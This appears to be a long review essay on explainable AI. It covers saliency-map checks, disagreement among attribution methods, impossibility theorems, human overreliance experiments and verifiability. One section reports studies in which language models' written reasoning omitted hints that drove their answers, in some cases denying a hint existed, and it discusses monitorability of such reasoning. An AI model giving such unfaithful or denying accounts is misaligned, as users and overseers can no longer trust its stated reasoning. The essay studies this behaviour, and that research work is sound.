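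Guided Grad-CAM also failed. Selvaraju and colleagues had added guided backpropagation to Grad-CAM to bring out a cat's stripes, but the stripes on such a map may reflect the photograph more than the network.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained new networks on shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95 percent of the shuffled labels but did no better than chance on new images. For a handwritten zero, guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit as relevant. If a map looks the same whether the network was trained on real diagnoses or randomly assigned ones, it can't explain how CT scans relate to diagnoses.

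People are poor at judging by eye whether a heat map depends on the model. Integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients along the path from a blank image to the real one, still showed the outline of a bird after Adebayo and colleagues had randomised several blocks of the model's layers. But the signs, which show whether each pixel counted for or against the label, had stopped correlating with those in the original map almost at once. They also ran an ordinary edge detector, which uses no model or training data, and its pictures looked strikingly like some of the heat maps.

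*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the results of these tests depend on the task. Guided backpropagation passed the paper's modified tests, in which images contained several objects but only one determined the label. A method that fails on one task may therefore work on another. Passing shows only that the map depends on the network in some way, and usually nobody knows what the correct map would look like.

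### Several explanations of one output

A user who has no correct explanation to compare against might run several methods and see whether they agree. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists who regularly used explanation tools. Twenty-two almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One described a loan refusal where one explanation showed a bankruptcy contributing to the refusal and another showed it weighing against refusal. This participant thought the prediction could be trusted with the first explanation but not with the second. That judgement depends on which explanation makes more sense, but the one that makes more sense may not reflect what the model did.

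Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on four real datasets and found that they often disagreed. They measured agreement in several ways, including the share of top features that two explanations have in common. On this measure, two lists of five features that share three score 0.6, regardless of order. They also showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists. In 86 percent of responses, the participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

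Conflicting explanations can both be correct if the methods answer different questions. Suppose an applicant earns £30,000. His income counts in his favour if the method compares him with someone who earns nothing, and against him if it compares him with an average applicant on £35,000. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of these methods, concludes that all of them make assumptions like this choice of comparison, and that anyone who reports an attribution should state those assumptions. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), which deals with flood detection from radar images, notes that even a single method can give different attributions for the same prediction when its settings change.

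*XALIGN* (2026), a tool for comparing explanations, advises analysts to investigate further where explanation methods disagree, as they sometimes do on the direction of a feature's effect. That seems sensible, but agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. On a German credit dataset, three methods gave similar patterns for features such as the size and duration of the loan, but two of the three were versions of SHAP, so they could easily share a mistake.

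Explanations can also differ because the models do. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) made 93,510 comparisons across 24 datasets and found that models of different types can make equivalent predictions but receive different attributions. A bank could switch to a different type of model, make the same decisions, and find that its stated reasons had changed. Each set of reasons might be faithful to its own model, but a loan officer couldn't present either as the reason similar applicants default.

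### What the impossibility theorems prove

Users often want to know what the output would do if a feature were slightly higher or lower. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that a large group of methods can fail to answer this question any better than guessing. The theorem covers methods with two properties:

- **Completeness:** the attributions add up, as Shapley values do, to the difference between this output and the average for some comparison cases, called the baseline.
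- **Linearity:** if the model treats each feature separately and adds up the results, each feature gets the attribution it would get on its own.

SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

For example, suppose a system estimates risk from lactate alone, and the method compares a patient whose reading is 4 with a typical patient whose reading is 1. If the system gives the first patient 60 percent and the second 20 percent, completeness requires an attribution of +40. The doctor sees that +40 whether risk rises steadily with lactate or peaks at 3 and is already falling at 4. In the first case, a reading of 3.5 would have produced a lower score, and in the second, a higher one.

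Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this happens quite generally. For any attribution and any behaviour near the patient's reading, a flexible enough family of models contains a model with both. They then imagine a user who tries to tell two behaviours apart, such as rising and falling, from the attribution alone. Her specificity is the chance that she recognises the first behaviour when it is present, and her sensitivity is the chance that she recognises the second, in each case for whichever model makes her do worst. The theorem states that

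$$\text{specificity} \;\le\; 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Tossing a coin gives her 0.5 for each, which already reaches this limit.

The proof requires two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary around its current value, and the baseline must include values outside the range the user is asking about. Second, the family of models must be flexible enough to behave in the chosen way near the case and to follow straight-line segments elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size are flexible enough, but linear models are not, and most attribution methods give the right answer for them.

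The theorem concerns the worst case, so SHAP's attributions might still work for most networks trained on real data. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They tested how well each method predicted whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients came close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on tables of data, but on images every method was comparable to guessing.

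They recommend choosing a precise question and then running the model many times to answer it. If there is a limit on how sharply the output can change, one can calculate how many runs are needed. In their example, a user wants to know whether a 5 percent change in ten pixels can shift the output by more than 1 percent. About 20,000 runs would detect this over 90 percent of the time, with no false alarms. By their formula, five runs would be enough for a single feature. The doctor's question about lactate concerns a single feature, and a hospital could answer it by letting her enter other readings and see the scores.

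*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) extends these limits by examining how much an explanation narrows down what the model could be. It starts with all the models that would give this output for this case, then keeps only those that would also give this explanation. The explanation counts as informative if the remaining set is less complex than the original one, by a standard measure from learning theory. SHAP is not informative in this sense if one knows only that the model is a decision tree, but it becomes informative if one also knows that the tree is shallow. Counterfactuals become informative if there is a known limit on how fast the output can change.

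Günther and colleagues suggest that developers could disclose how simple or robust the model is, or confirm that an explanation holds throughout a region around the case. They conclude that without such assurances, current local explanations are meaningless. That goes too far for some purposes. An applicant who learns that an income of £45,000 would have got him the loan has learned something true and useful about the bank's model, even if the set of possible models remains just as complex. Their conclusion does apply to a user who wants to generalise from one explanation to similar cases.

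Two papers from 2026 add further objections. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* constructs models for which SHAP's scores are misleading, and argues that such scores can mislead human decision makers. *The Attribution Impossibility*, a preprint, considers features that carry nearly the same information, such as a patient's weight and body mass index. It claims that no ranking of such features can be faithful, stable and complete at once, and that rankings based on a single model can flip up to half the time. A doctor who wrote that weight mattered more than body mass index might therefore be reporting an order that arose by chance when the model was trained.

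### Reasoning that language models write out

A language model's explanation is easier to read and repeat than a list of attributions. A chain of thought is the series of steps a model writes out before it answers. To test whether this text is faithful, researchers commonly ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint in the prompt that points to a different answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions it.

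Barez and colleagues describe a well-known early test from 2023, in which Turpin and colleagues arranged the options in the prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked the option in that position, but their explanations never mentioned the pattern. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 percent on one suite of tasks. The models still produced detailed arguments for the wrong answers, so a reader couldn't treat a detailed argument as a sign that the answer was right.

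In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems at length before answering. They put an answer into the prompt and checked whether the models acknowledged using it. According to Barez and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it about 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 percent. Another study that Barez and colleagues cite put DeepSeek-R1 at 59 percent and DeepSeek-V3, which lacks this training, at 7 percent. The training seems to help, but the two figures for DeepSeek-R1 suggest the result depends heavily on the test. These models are more than a year old, so the exact rates may not hold for their successors.

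A lawyer can give a model a hint without meaning to. If she writes that she is inclined to settle and asks for advice, the model may recommend settling because of her remark but cite only the facts of the case as its reasons. She would think she had a second opinion, although the model had mostly repeated hers.

The user cannot find out what the system actually did by asking it. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier findings in which the reasoning text included a denial that the question contained any hint, even though a hint had affected the answer.

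Written reasoning can also be unfaithful when nobody has planted anything. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for cases where a model gives the same answer to logically contradictory questions and supports it with different arguments. For example, it might answer "no" when asked whether one river is longer than another, and "no" again when asked the reverse. Reasoning models did better than others but were still not entirely faithful. Barez and colleagues describe another pattern, in which a model calculates the long side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value of 13 in the next step without mentioning the change. The final answer is right, but following the written steps would give a different one.

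One likely cause is that a network does many things in parallel, while text presents one step after another. Researchers who traced an Anthropic model's internal features found that it added 36 and 59 partly by looking up the approximate size of the sum. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of carrying digits from one column to the next. A network may also have several routes to the same answer. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a model finding the square root of 144 gave the same answer after the step "144 = 12 × 12" was deleted from its reasoning.

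Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that hint experiments count incomplete explanations as unfaithful, when any short text about a vast computation has to leave things out. They repeated the hint experiments with three small models, and at least 80 percent of the explanations were unfaithful by the usual standard. In one of their other tests on these unfaithful explanations, they replaced each explanation with three dots and checked whether the answer changed. It changed in more than 20 percent of cases in many settings, and in 60 percent in one setting, which shows that the written reasoning had affected the answer even though it never mentioned the hint. Further analysis suggested that part of the hint's influence had passed through the reasoning.

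They also generated many explanations for each question, reasoning that a hint omitted only for brevity should eventually appear. When the hint was the opinion of a Stanford professor, one model had a nearly 90 percent chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. The other two models stayed below 50 percent. When the hint was hidden in the formatting or in metadata, extra attempts made little difference.

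Zaman and Srivastava are right that silence about a hint doesn't prove that the rest of the reasoning is false. But this is limited reassurance for someone who reads one explanation before signing off on the output. If a model mentions the hint in only 13 percent of its explanations, there is about an 89 percent chance that at least one of 16 independent attempts will mention it, but a user who reads only one will usually not see it. And if the omitted factor decided the answer, the explanation is no safer to repeat because it is called incomplete rather than unfaithful.

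*Lie to Me* (2026), reviewing earlier work on reasoning models, reports a related distinction between faithfulness and monitorability, which is roughly how well a reader can use the reasoning to track what the model is doing. A model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor because its reasoning leaves out key factors, and this varies sharply between model families. *Lie to Me* also cites evidence that internal reasoning may be more faithful than the text users see. If so, a lawyer whose product shows her only a polished answer has less information about how the model reached it than the researchers who ran the tests.

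Even researchers often assume that a model's written reasoning shows how it reached its answer. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers about chain of thought, and found that 21.7 percent made claims that depended on the reasoning being faithful. Among medical papers, 14 out of 35 did so, although that is a small sample.

Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Follow the Norm* that a model's stated reasons can serve as evidence for auditors even if the model produced them after the fact, because people who hold someone to account also judge the explanation offered and not the hidden process behind it. In their experiments, models they had trained on norm-breaking examples justified their choices by self-interest, so the reasons revealed something about the training. Such evidence is more useful to an auditor who compares hundreds of outputs than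 to a lawyer who must answer for one.

### Explanations as idealised models

Defenders of post-hoc explanation reply that critics demand too much. Scientists routinely learn from models that are false in some respects. The ideal gas law, for example, treats molecules as if they took up no space, yet it predicts the pressure in a tyre quite well. Oh uses this analogy to defend approximate explanations of AI systems, and adds that people must know where an explanation departs from the system. Barez and colleagues partly agree. They do not require an explanation to describe every computation, citing the philosopher Fleisher's argument that an idealised account may be enough for meaningful understanding of a model.

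This defence works only if the explanation keeps whatever makes a difference to the question at hand. Physicists can ignore the size of gas molecules at ordinary pressures because it hardly affects the result, and they know the approximation fails at very high pressures. The planted hints did change the answer, and an explanation that omits such a factor leaves out what the user needed to know.

The user must also know where the approximation stops working. Someone who uses the gas law can look up the conditions under which it holds, but a doctor who receives a list of attributions seldom gets anything comparable. The disclosures Günther and colleagues propose would help, since a supplier would have to state the range of cases in which an explanation holds. Oh acknowledges that he has not made his own idea of limits measurable. His defence also covers only models built for scientific discovery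 and leaves out generative models, so it doesn't extend to the lawyer's draft.

Finally, somebody has to check the explanation against real-world evidence. Oh's main example is a study of type 2 diabetes by Klein and colleagues, who trained networks to recognise the disease in images of pancreatic tissue. Most accounts of the disease centre on beta cells, but the best network relied on other cell types and on nerve tissue. The explanations also highlighted fat cells near the islets, the clusters of cells that produce insulin. Klein and colleagues then measured the distances and found that islets were significantly closer to fat cells in people with diabetes, after allowing for age, sex and body mass index. They can vouch for that result because they measured it, and it would stand even if the explanation that prompted the measurement had been unfaithful.

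## Do explanations help users notice wrong outputs?

Even a faithful explanation is of little use to someone who reads it and still accepts a wrong output. LIME's explanations helped people realise that the husky classifier was bad in general, but a doctor or analyst who signs for one output needs to notice when that output is wrong. Researchers test whether explanations help with this by giving people advice that is sometimes wrong and recording how often they accept it.

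### What overall accuracy hides

A person overrelies on a system if she accepts a wrong output that she could have rejected, and underrelies on it if she rejects a correct one. Her reliance is appropriate if she accepts correct outputs and rejects wrong ones. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) measures overreliance as the share of wrong outputs that people accept, so someone who accepts 8 out of 10 wrong suggestions has an overreliance of 80 percent.

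Organisations often pair a person with a system in the hope of complementary performance, where the two together do better than either would alone. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, looked at eight earlier studies in which explanations had made people more accurate. In all of them, the system would have done better without the person. In one study, people trying to spot deceptive hotel reviews were right 51.1 percent of the time alone and 74.6 percent with the system, but the system alone was right 87.0 percent of the time. In such a study, anything that persuades people to agree with the system more often will raise their accuracy, even if it doesn't help them judge its outputs.

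Accuracy can rise while people catch fewer errors, as this invented example shows. A radiologist checks 100 X-rays for fractures, using a system that answers yes or no and gets 80 of them right.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| System right, she accepts | 66 | 77 |
| System right, she rejects (underreliance) | 14 | 3 |
| System wrong, she rejects | 12 | 5 |
| System wrong, she accepts (overreliance) | 8 | 15 |
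| **Her final answer is right** | **78** | **82** |

With explanations, the user is right more often than the system alone. If she would be right 75 percent of the time by herself, this is complementary performance, meaning that she and the system are more accurate together than either is alone. Yet she now accepts 15 of the system's 20 mistakes, compared with 8 when she had no explanations. She makes fewer mistakes overall because she has almost stopped rejecting correct answers. A hospital might reasonably prefer this result, but it couldn't claim that explanations had made her better at catching errors.

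Some studies can't detect overreliance. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, all the diagnostic advice was correct, so a participant who accepted it without reading it would have got every case right.

### Explanations that increase agreement

Bansal and colleagues designed an experiment in which people could not do well just by accepting every answer the system gave. They recruited 1,626 paid online crowd workers, and about 100 people completed each version. Some judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive or negative. Others answered logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school entrance exam. The system was right on 84 percent of the reviews and 65 percent of the logic questions, close to what people managed alone. For the reviews, participants earned an extra bonus only if they got more than 90 percent right.

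Most participants saw the system's answer and its confidence, and some of them also saw an explanation. For the reviews, LIME highlighted the words that had influenced the answer. For the logic questions, one of the researchers wrote a short argument for each option, including the wrong ones.

People judging beer reviews were right 89 percent of the time when they saw only the system's answer and confidence score, compared with 82 percent without help. People and the system together did better than either alone, but adding LIME's highlights did not significantly change people's accuracy, which was 88 percent. Explanations made no significant difference in the other tasks either. For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the system's preferred answer made people more accurate when the system was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the two effects largely cancelled out.

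Book reviews were an exception, where explaining the preferred answer improved accuracy by 5 percent when the system was wrong. Most people could classify those reviews correctly without help, so the system's mistakes were easy to see. Participants also learned after each answer whether they had been right. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants began to rely on the system less after seeing several obvious mistakes.

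In another version, the explanation also included reasons for the second most likely answer when the system was unsure. People agreed with the system less often in those cases, but their final accuracy did not improve significantly. A person who doubts a suggestion still has to find the right answer. Participants also liked some explanations that did not help them much. On beer reviews, 70 percent called the assistance useful when it included explanations written by a person for the uncertain cases, compared with 57 percent of those who saw only confidence scores.

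### Making people think first

If explanations mainly encourage agreement, designers could make users think before they agree. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such designs, known as cognitive forcing functions. Participants had to click a button to see the system's suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or make their own decision first, which they could then revise.

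Crowd workers looked at a photograph of a meal, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate from a list of about ten, and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated system identified the right ingredient 75 percent of the time. It also listed the ingredients it had recognised and estimated how much carbohydrate each replacement would save. The analysis covered 199 workers, some of whom worked without the system. The table gives the share of answers that named the right ingredient.

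| | No system | Explanation shown at once | Made to think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions the system got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Making people think first made no significant difference over all questions. When the system was wrong, however, people got 27 percent of answers right if they had to think first, compared with 8 percent if the explanation appeared at once. Overreliance was also lower, at 48 percent rather than 64 percent. Thinking first recovered a little under half of what people lost by seeing a wrong suggestion. But when the system was right, judging from the averages, it lowered accuracy from roughly 72 percent to 67 percent.

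The errors were also visible on the screen. The system was wrong only when it failed to recognise the main ingredient, so a participant could see, say, rice in the photograph but not in the list. Most participants did not act on this mismatch. However, every suggestion in the experiment came with an explanation, so the results can't separate the harm caused by the explanations from the harm caused by the suggestions themselves.

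People who trusted the system more, or who were more eager to use it often, tended to perform worse. A deployer that chooses between designs by asking users which they prefer may therefore choose one that leaves more errors unnoticed.

### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that overreliance is often a choice, although people may not make it consciously. Checking takes effort, and people weigh that effort against what they expect to gain from it. In a simplified form, a person has reason to check an output when

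$$p \times v > c$$

Here *p* is the chance that the output is wrong, *v* is what the user gains by correcting it, and *c* is the cost of checking. If one output in five is wrong and a correct answer earns 50 cents, a check that always works is worth 10 cents on average. If only one output in a hundred is wrong, the same check is worth half a cent. Users therefore have less reason to look for errors in a more accurate system, although each remaining error does just as much harm.

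Vasconcelos and colleagues think an explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking the output easier. In their view, earlier experiments found no benefit because reading the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. They tested this idea in five studies with 731 crowd workers, who had to work out which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated system suggested an exit, and its accuracy was usually 80 percent. In some versions it also highlighted its path through the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

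The first study varied the size of the maze. Highlighting the path made no clear difference to overreliance in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares, but reduced it in mazes of 50 by 50, which are much harder to solve alone. The second study replaced the highlighted path with written directions such as "left, up, right", which people had to trace for themselves. Overreliance was higher with the directions than with highlights, and further analysis found no difference between the directions and no explanation.

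In the third study, everything after the illegal crossing appeared in blue, and no participant accepted a wrong exit. Only 15 people saw this version, so the true rate may not be zero. The fourth study varied the payment for each correct answer, and people overrelied less when they earned 50 cents per maze than when they earned one cent. In the last study, people put a higher money value on explanations that were easier to understand and on explanations for harder mazes.

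These results show that explanations can help people catch errors, even without a design that forces them to think. But a highlighted path is an unusual explanation. If it reaches an exit without crossing a wall, it proves that the exit is right, however the system found it. LIME's highlighted words and Shapley values don't prove that an output is right. Vasconcelos and colleagues also paired every wrong suggestion with a visibly broken path, whereas a real system may give a convincing explanation for a wrong output.

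### Clinicians and a biased model

These participants were all crowd workers doing tasks that needed no training. Clinicians might do better because they know which reasons make medical sense. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Sarah Jabbour told The Hospitalist that regulatory guidance had suggested explanations could reduce the harm from biased systems, but that nobody had shown whether they did.

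The clinicians read nine descriptions of hospital patients and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a lung condition). According to MDedge, 226 of them were in the group that saw explanations with the system's predictions and 231 in the group that did not. Some of the predictions came from a model the researchers had deliberately biased.

Jabbour and colleagues report that clinicians' accuracy rose 4.4 percentage points above their baseline with the ordinary model and its explanations. With the biased model, accuracy fell by 11.3 points, and explanations did not prevent the drop. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations visibly highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

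This seems to conflict with the husky experiment, in which almost everyone spotted the snow. One difference is that its participants had to say whether they trusted the classifier and what it was using, while the clinicians had to diagnose patients. To catch the bias, the clinicians had to treat the explanation as evidence about the model while looking for evidence about the patient.

Explanations may add little even when nobody has biased the model. A 2026 review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Working on their own, they were right 82.5 percent of the time, compared with 87.7 percent when they saw the system's prediction. Adding a heat map raised this to 88.5 percent, which was not a significant improvement. These overall figures don't show how many of the system's errors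 the neurosurgeons caught. The evidence in this field is also generally weak, since the review rated only eight studies, or 15.7 percent, as having a low risk of bias.

### Advice from language models

A language model can explain its answer in sentences, which a doctor may find easier to assess than a heat map. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and at least one scan. The first group had no help. The second saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, the third saw its list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, and the fourth saw its diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

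Radiologists were most accurate when they saw step-by-step reasoning. Their accuracy was 12.2 percentage points higher than that of radiologists without help, and 7.2 points higher than that of those who saw the plain diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helps doctors identify and correct the model's errors.

Their figures for wrong diagnoses offer little support for that conclusion. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning followed wrong diagnoses 30.4 percent of the time. With the plain diagnosis, the figure was 25.0 percent when the accompanying text was correct and 30.6 percent when it was not. Part of the gain may have come from better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80 percent of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75 percent when it gave a plain diagnosis. The advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for this difference. It was no longer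 significant when the analysis covered only cases where every form of advice was equally right or wrong, but Spitzer and colleagues point out that this excludes the cases where the advice mattered most.

More surprisingly, radiologists shown the list of possible diagnoses followed a wrong first suggestion 63.3 percent of the time when its explanation was correct and 80.0 percent when it was not, even though doctors draw up such lists partly to avoid settling on an answer too early. However, the comparison rests on few cases, and the groups faced different errors. GPT-4's first suggestion was wrong in seven of the 20 cases, while its step-by-step diagnosis was wrong in four.

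In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) also offered alternatives, but to people without specialist training. They started with 1,886 questions, which included long reading passages, expert-level science and conversations in which an AI assistant might be deceiving its user. They selected questions on which GPT-5-mini was least confident and showed participants the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation.

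On the 122 questions in the main analysis, participants' accuracy rose from 28.4 percent to 38.3 percent, slightly above the model's 37.7 percent. Most of the improvement came from questions the model had answered correctly, where accuracy rose from 43.5 to 60.9 percent. On questions it had answered wrongly, the rise from 19.3 to 24.6 percent was not statistically significant. Participants adopted the model's suggestion 77 percent of the time when it was right and 61 percent when it was wrong.

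The suggestions may still have helped when the model was wrong. The 95 percent confidence interval for the effect runs from a loss of 2.2 points to a gain of 12.7 and overlaps with the interval for questions the model got right. Only 46 people took part in this condition. The result fits the earlier experiments, but no group saw the two answers without explanations, so we can't separate the effect of the explanations from that of the answers.

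Xu and colleagues also found that suggestions helped people answer questions about long texts, because they showed readers what to look for. Suggestions did harm on tedious problems, such as deeply nested true-or-false expressions, which a careful person could work out alone. Participants tended to fix on the first suggestion even when the second was correct.

Bansal and colleagues found that confidence scores worked about as well as explanations, but these scores are useful only if they are lower when the model is wrong. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini's confidence on the conversations about deception was no better than chance at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones.

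### Where the process breaks down

To catch an error, a user has to suspect that an output might be wrong, check it, find the error, and act on it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on chatbots and similar tools that a company, hospital or employer offers to its users. It distinguishes scepticism (suspecting that an output might be wrong), verification (checking it) and reliance (whether the output affects the decision). All 18 studies it lists examine reliance, but only six examine verification and two examine scepticism. So when an explanation fails to reduce reliance, it is often unclear whether people never suspected an error or looked for one and missed it.

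Vasconcelos and colleagues attribute many failures to the effort of checking. Their maze experiments support this directly, because people's behaviour changed when the researchers varied that effort. Xu and colleagues' results with tedious logic problems also fit, but the biased model in the hospital study fits less well, since clinicians could see at a glance that the explanation pointed to bone density. They may not have looked, or may not have realised that this mattered.

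Fluency is another possible cause. A well-written explanation can make an answer seem complete, so the reader stops asking questions. In one experiment that Blanchard and colleagues describe, explanations led people to rate a language model's responses more highly, ask fewer follow-up questions and rely more on wrong answers, whereas links to sources reduced that reliance. The results on the logic questions are consistent with this, because participants read a neat argument for the wrong option. But length and detail alone don't explain the results. In the radiology experiment, the step-by-step reasoning was about 190 words long, three times the length of the plain output, yet radiologists who saw it were no more likely to follow wrong advice than those who saw the plain output.

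People may also lack the knowledge to recognise a mistake. This fits the difference between book reviews, where most readers could see the system was wrong, and Xu and colleagues' science questions, where few participants had the necessary training. The clinicians failed even though they knew medicine, perhaps because they did not know how such models go wrong. Blanchard and colleagues cite an experiment in which descriptions of where a system tended to fail helped people spot its errors in three fields. General warnings were much less effective. Medical students who saw the notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes took its diagnostic advice about as often as those who did not.

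The descriptions that worked were about the tool as a whole, but they can also help users check individual outputs. A radiologist who knows that her system often misses hairline fractures knows which outputs to examine closely.

### From crowd workers to professionals

A doctor or lawyer who signs off on a wrong answer may harm somebody and damage her own career, while a crowd worker has little to lose. The payment experiment suggests that people check more when the stakes are higher, so professionals may overrely less than crowd workers on the same task. Professionals can also consult other sources, for instance by calling a pharmacist, whereas participants in the maze experiments had only the maze and the explanation.

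Other differences make errors harder to catch at work. A crowd worker has only the task to do, while an analyst with hundreds of flags an hour can check one carefully only by neglecting others. Bansal and colleagues' participants learned at once whether each answer was right, but a doctor may not learn for weeks, or ever, that a diagnosis was wrong. The systems in these experiments were also wrong quite often, between 16 and 35 percent of the time in the crowd studies by Bansal, Buçinca, Vasconcelos and their colleagues. People who use a tool that fails once in several hundred cases have less reason to check and less practice in recognising its errors.

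The effect sizes therefore may not carry over. People choosing ingredients accepted 64 percent of wrong outputs, but radiologists may accept more or fewer. The warning that explanations may not expose errors carries over better, because Jabbour and colleagues found the same failure among clinicians. However, those clinicians were reading descriptions of patients rather than treating them. A trial in working hospitals could show whether responsibility for a real patient makes people use explanations more critically, if it measured how many wrong outputs clinicians caught as well as their overall accuracy.

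Most of the experiments also had people accept or reject an answer, whereas a lawyer usually edits a draft. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, asked 47 people to write about a short story, with an AI suggestion for some of the tasks. Those who saw a fully written answer produced text closer to it in wording and tone. None of the suggestions contained errors, so the experiment did not test whether people would catch one. But it suggests that a lawyer could rewrite every sentence of a draft and still keep a false claim.

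## What makes an output checkable while the system stays opaque?

A lawyer who suspects that a draft brief contains a false claim can look up the cases it cites to find out whether each one exists and what the court held. She doesn't need to know anything about the language model that wrote the draft. In this respect the draft is verifiable. Verifiability is the degree to which the material that comes with an output lets a user tell whether the output is correct.

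*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves people's decisions only to the extent that it helps them verify the system's answer. The claim covers people who accept or reject advice on individual cases. The paper agrees that explanations can have other uses, such as helping developers find faults in a model.

### A route through a maze and a list of weights

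Their main example is a variant of the maze task from the last section. The system answers yes or no to whether any route leads to the exit, and marks a route when its answer is yes. Without the mark, the user must solve the maze herself or trust the answer without checking it. With the mark, she can accept the routes that cross no wall and save her effort for the mazes where the marked route fails.

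Fok and Weld compare this with NP-complete problems. Nobody knows a fast way to solve these in general, but anyone can check a proposed solution quickly. One example is colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points share a colour. Finding a colouring may take an enormous search, but checking one only requires looking at each link once.

If a user can always recognise a correct answer, she can gain even from a system that is usually wrong. Fok and Weld imagine a system that classifies 10 percent of images correctly and a person who classifies 80 percent correctly on her own. She accepts the system's answer when it is right and classifies the other 90 percent herself, so her expected accuracy is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 82 percent.

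In the maze, a legal route proves that there is a way out, but a route that runs through a wall doesn't prove that there is none. A small change to the question can also make the same explanation useless. If the user has to say which of three exits is nearest, a marked route to one exit doesn't show that the others are farther away. Fok and Weld conjecture that showing the shortest route to each exit would help, although the user would still have to trust that each route was the shortest.

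A system might forecast whether a defendant will be arrested again and show how much weight it gave to his age and prior offences. The forecast can be wrong even if the weights seem sensible to a judge, and it may be right even if they seem odd. A judge who ignores the forecast because the weights look odd has to start from scratch and has saved no time. Two men with identical records may also behave differently after release by chance, so nothing in those records could verify the forecast for either of them.

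The format of an explanation matters less than what it lets the user verify. If a system answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence that says so in a trusted encyclopedia, the user can confirm the answer from the highlight alone. But if the system calls a film review positive and highlights the praise in the opening lines, the user can't tell from the highlight that the review ends by calling the film terrible.

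Fok and Weld sorted 29 earlier results by whether the explanation allowed verification and whether people and system together did better than either alone. They judged that five of the explanations allowed verification, and these were the only five with a clear joint benefit. People and system also did better together in three other cases, but the system's answer and confidence were enough to produce that benefit without an explanation. The match is striking, but Fok and Weld did the sorting themselves and already knew the results. They also drew some fine distinctions, counting written reasons for answers about a long document as unverifiable in one study and interactive reasons for a similar task as verifiable in another.

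If Fok and Weld are right, an explanation need not be faithful to help with a single decision. They compare such an explanation to the justification a person works out after reaching an answer by intuition, which can still show that the answer is correct.

Verifiability, like opacity, depends on the user as well as the explanation. Fok and Weld cite psychological research on group problem-solving, in which a group tends to accept a correct answer if the members who could not find it know enough to recognise it. A route marked through a maze helps anyone who knows that walls block the way, whereas users must be able to read a court judgment to benefit from a citation to it.

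### Measuring error verifiability

*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure this for language models, called error verifiability. A rater, either a person or another model, judges whether an answer is correct. In one condition, the rater sees only the question and the answer. In the other, the rater also sees the justification, which is the reasoning or explanation that the model displays with its answer.

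The first condition shows which answers are hard to judge unaided. Together with whether the answer is actually right, it sorts the answers into four cells:

| Cell | The answer is | Verdict from the answer alone | Score of a user who accepts everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive (FP) | wrong | "right" | 0 |
| True negative (TN) | wrong | "wrong" | 0 |
| False negative (FN) | right | "wrong" | 1 |
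| True positive (TP) | right | "right" | 1 |

The score for each cell is the share of its answers that raters judge correctly once they can see the justification. The overall measure is the plain average of the four:

$$v_{\text{bal}} = \tfrac{1}{4}\,(v_{\text{FP}} + v_{\text{TN}} + v_{\text{FN}} + v_{\text{TP}})$$

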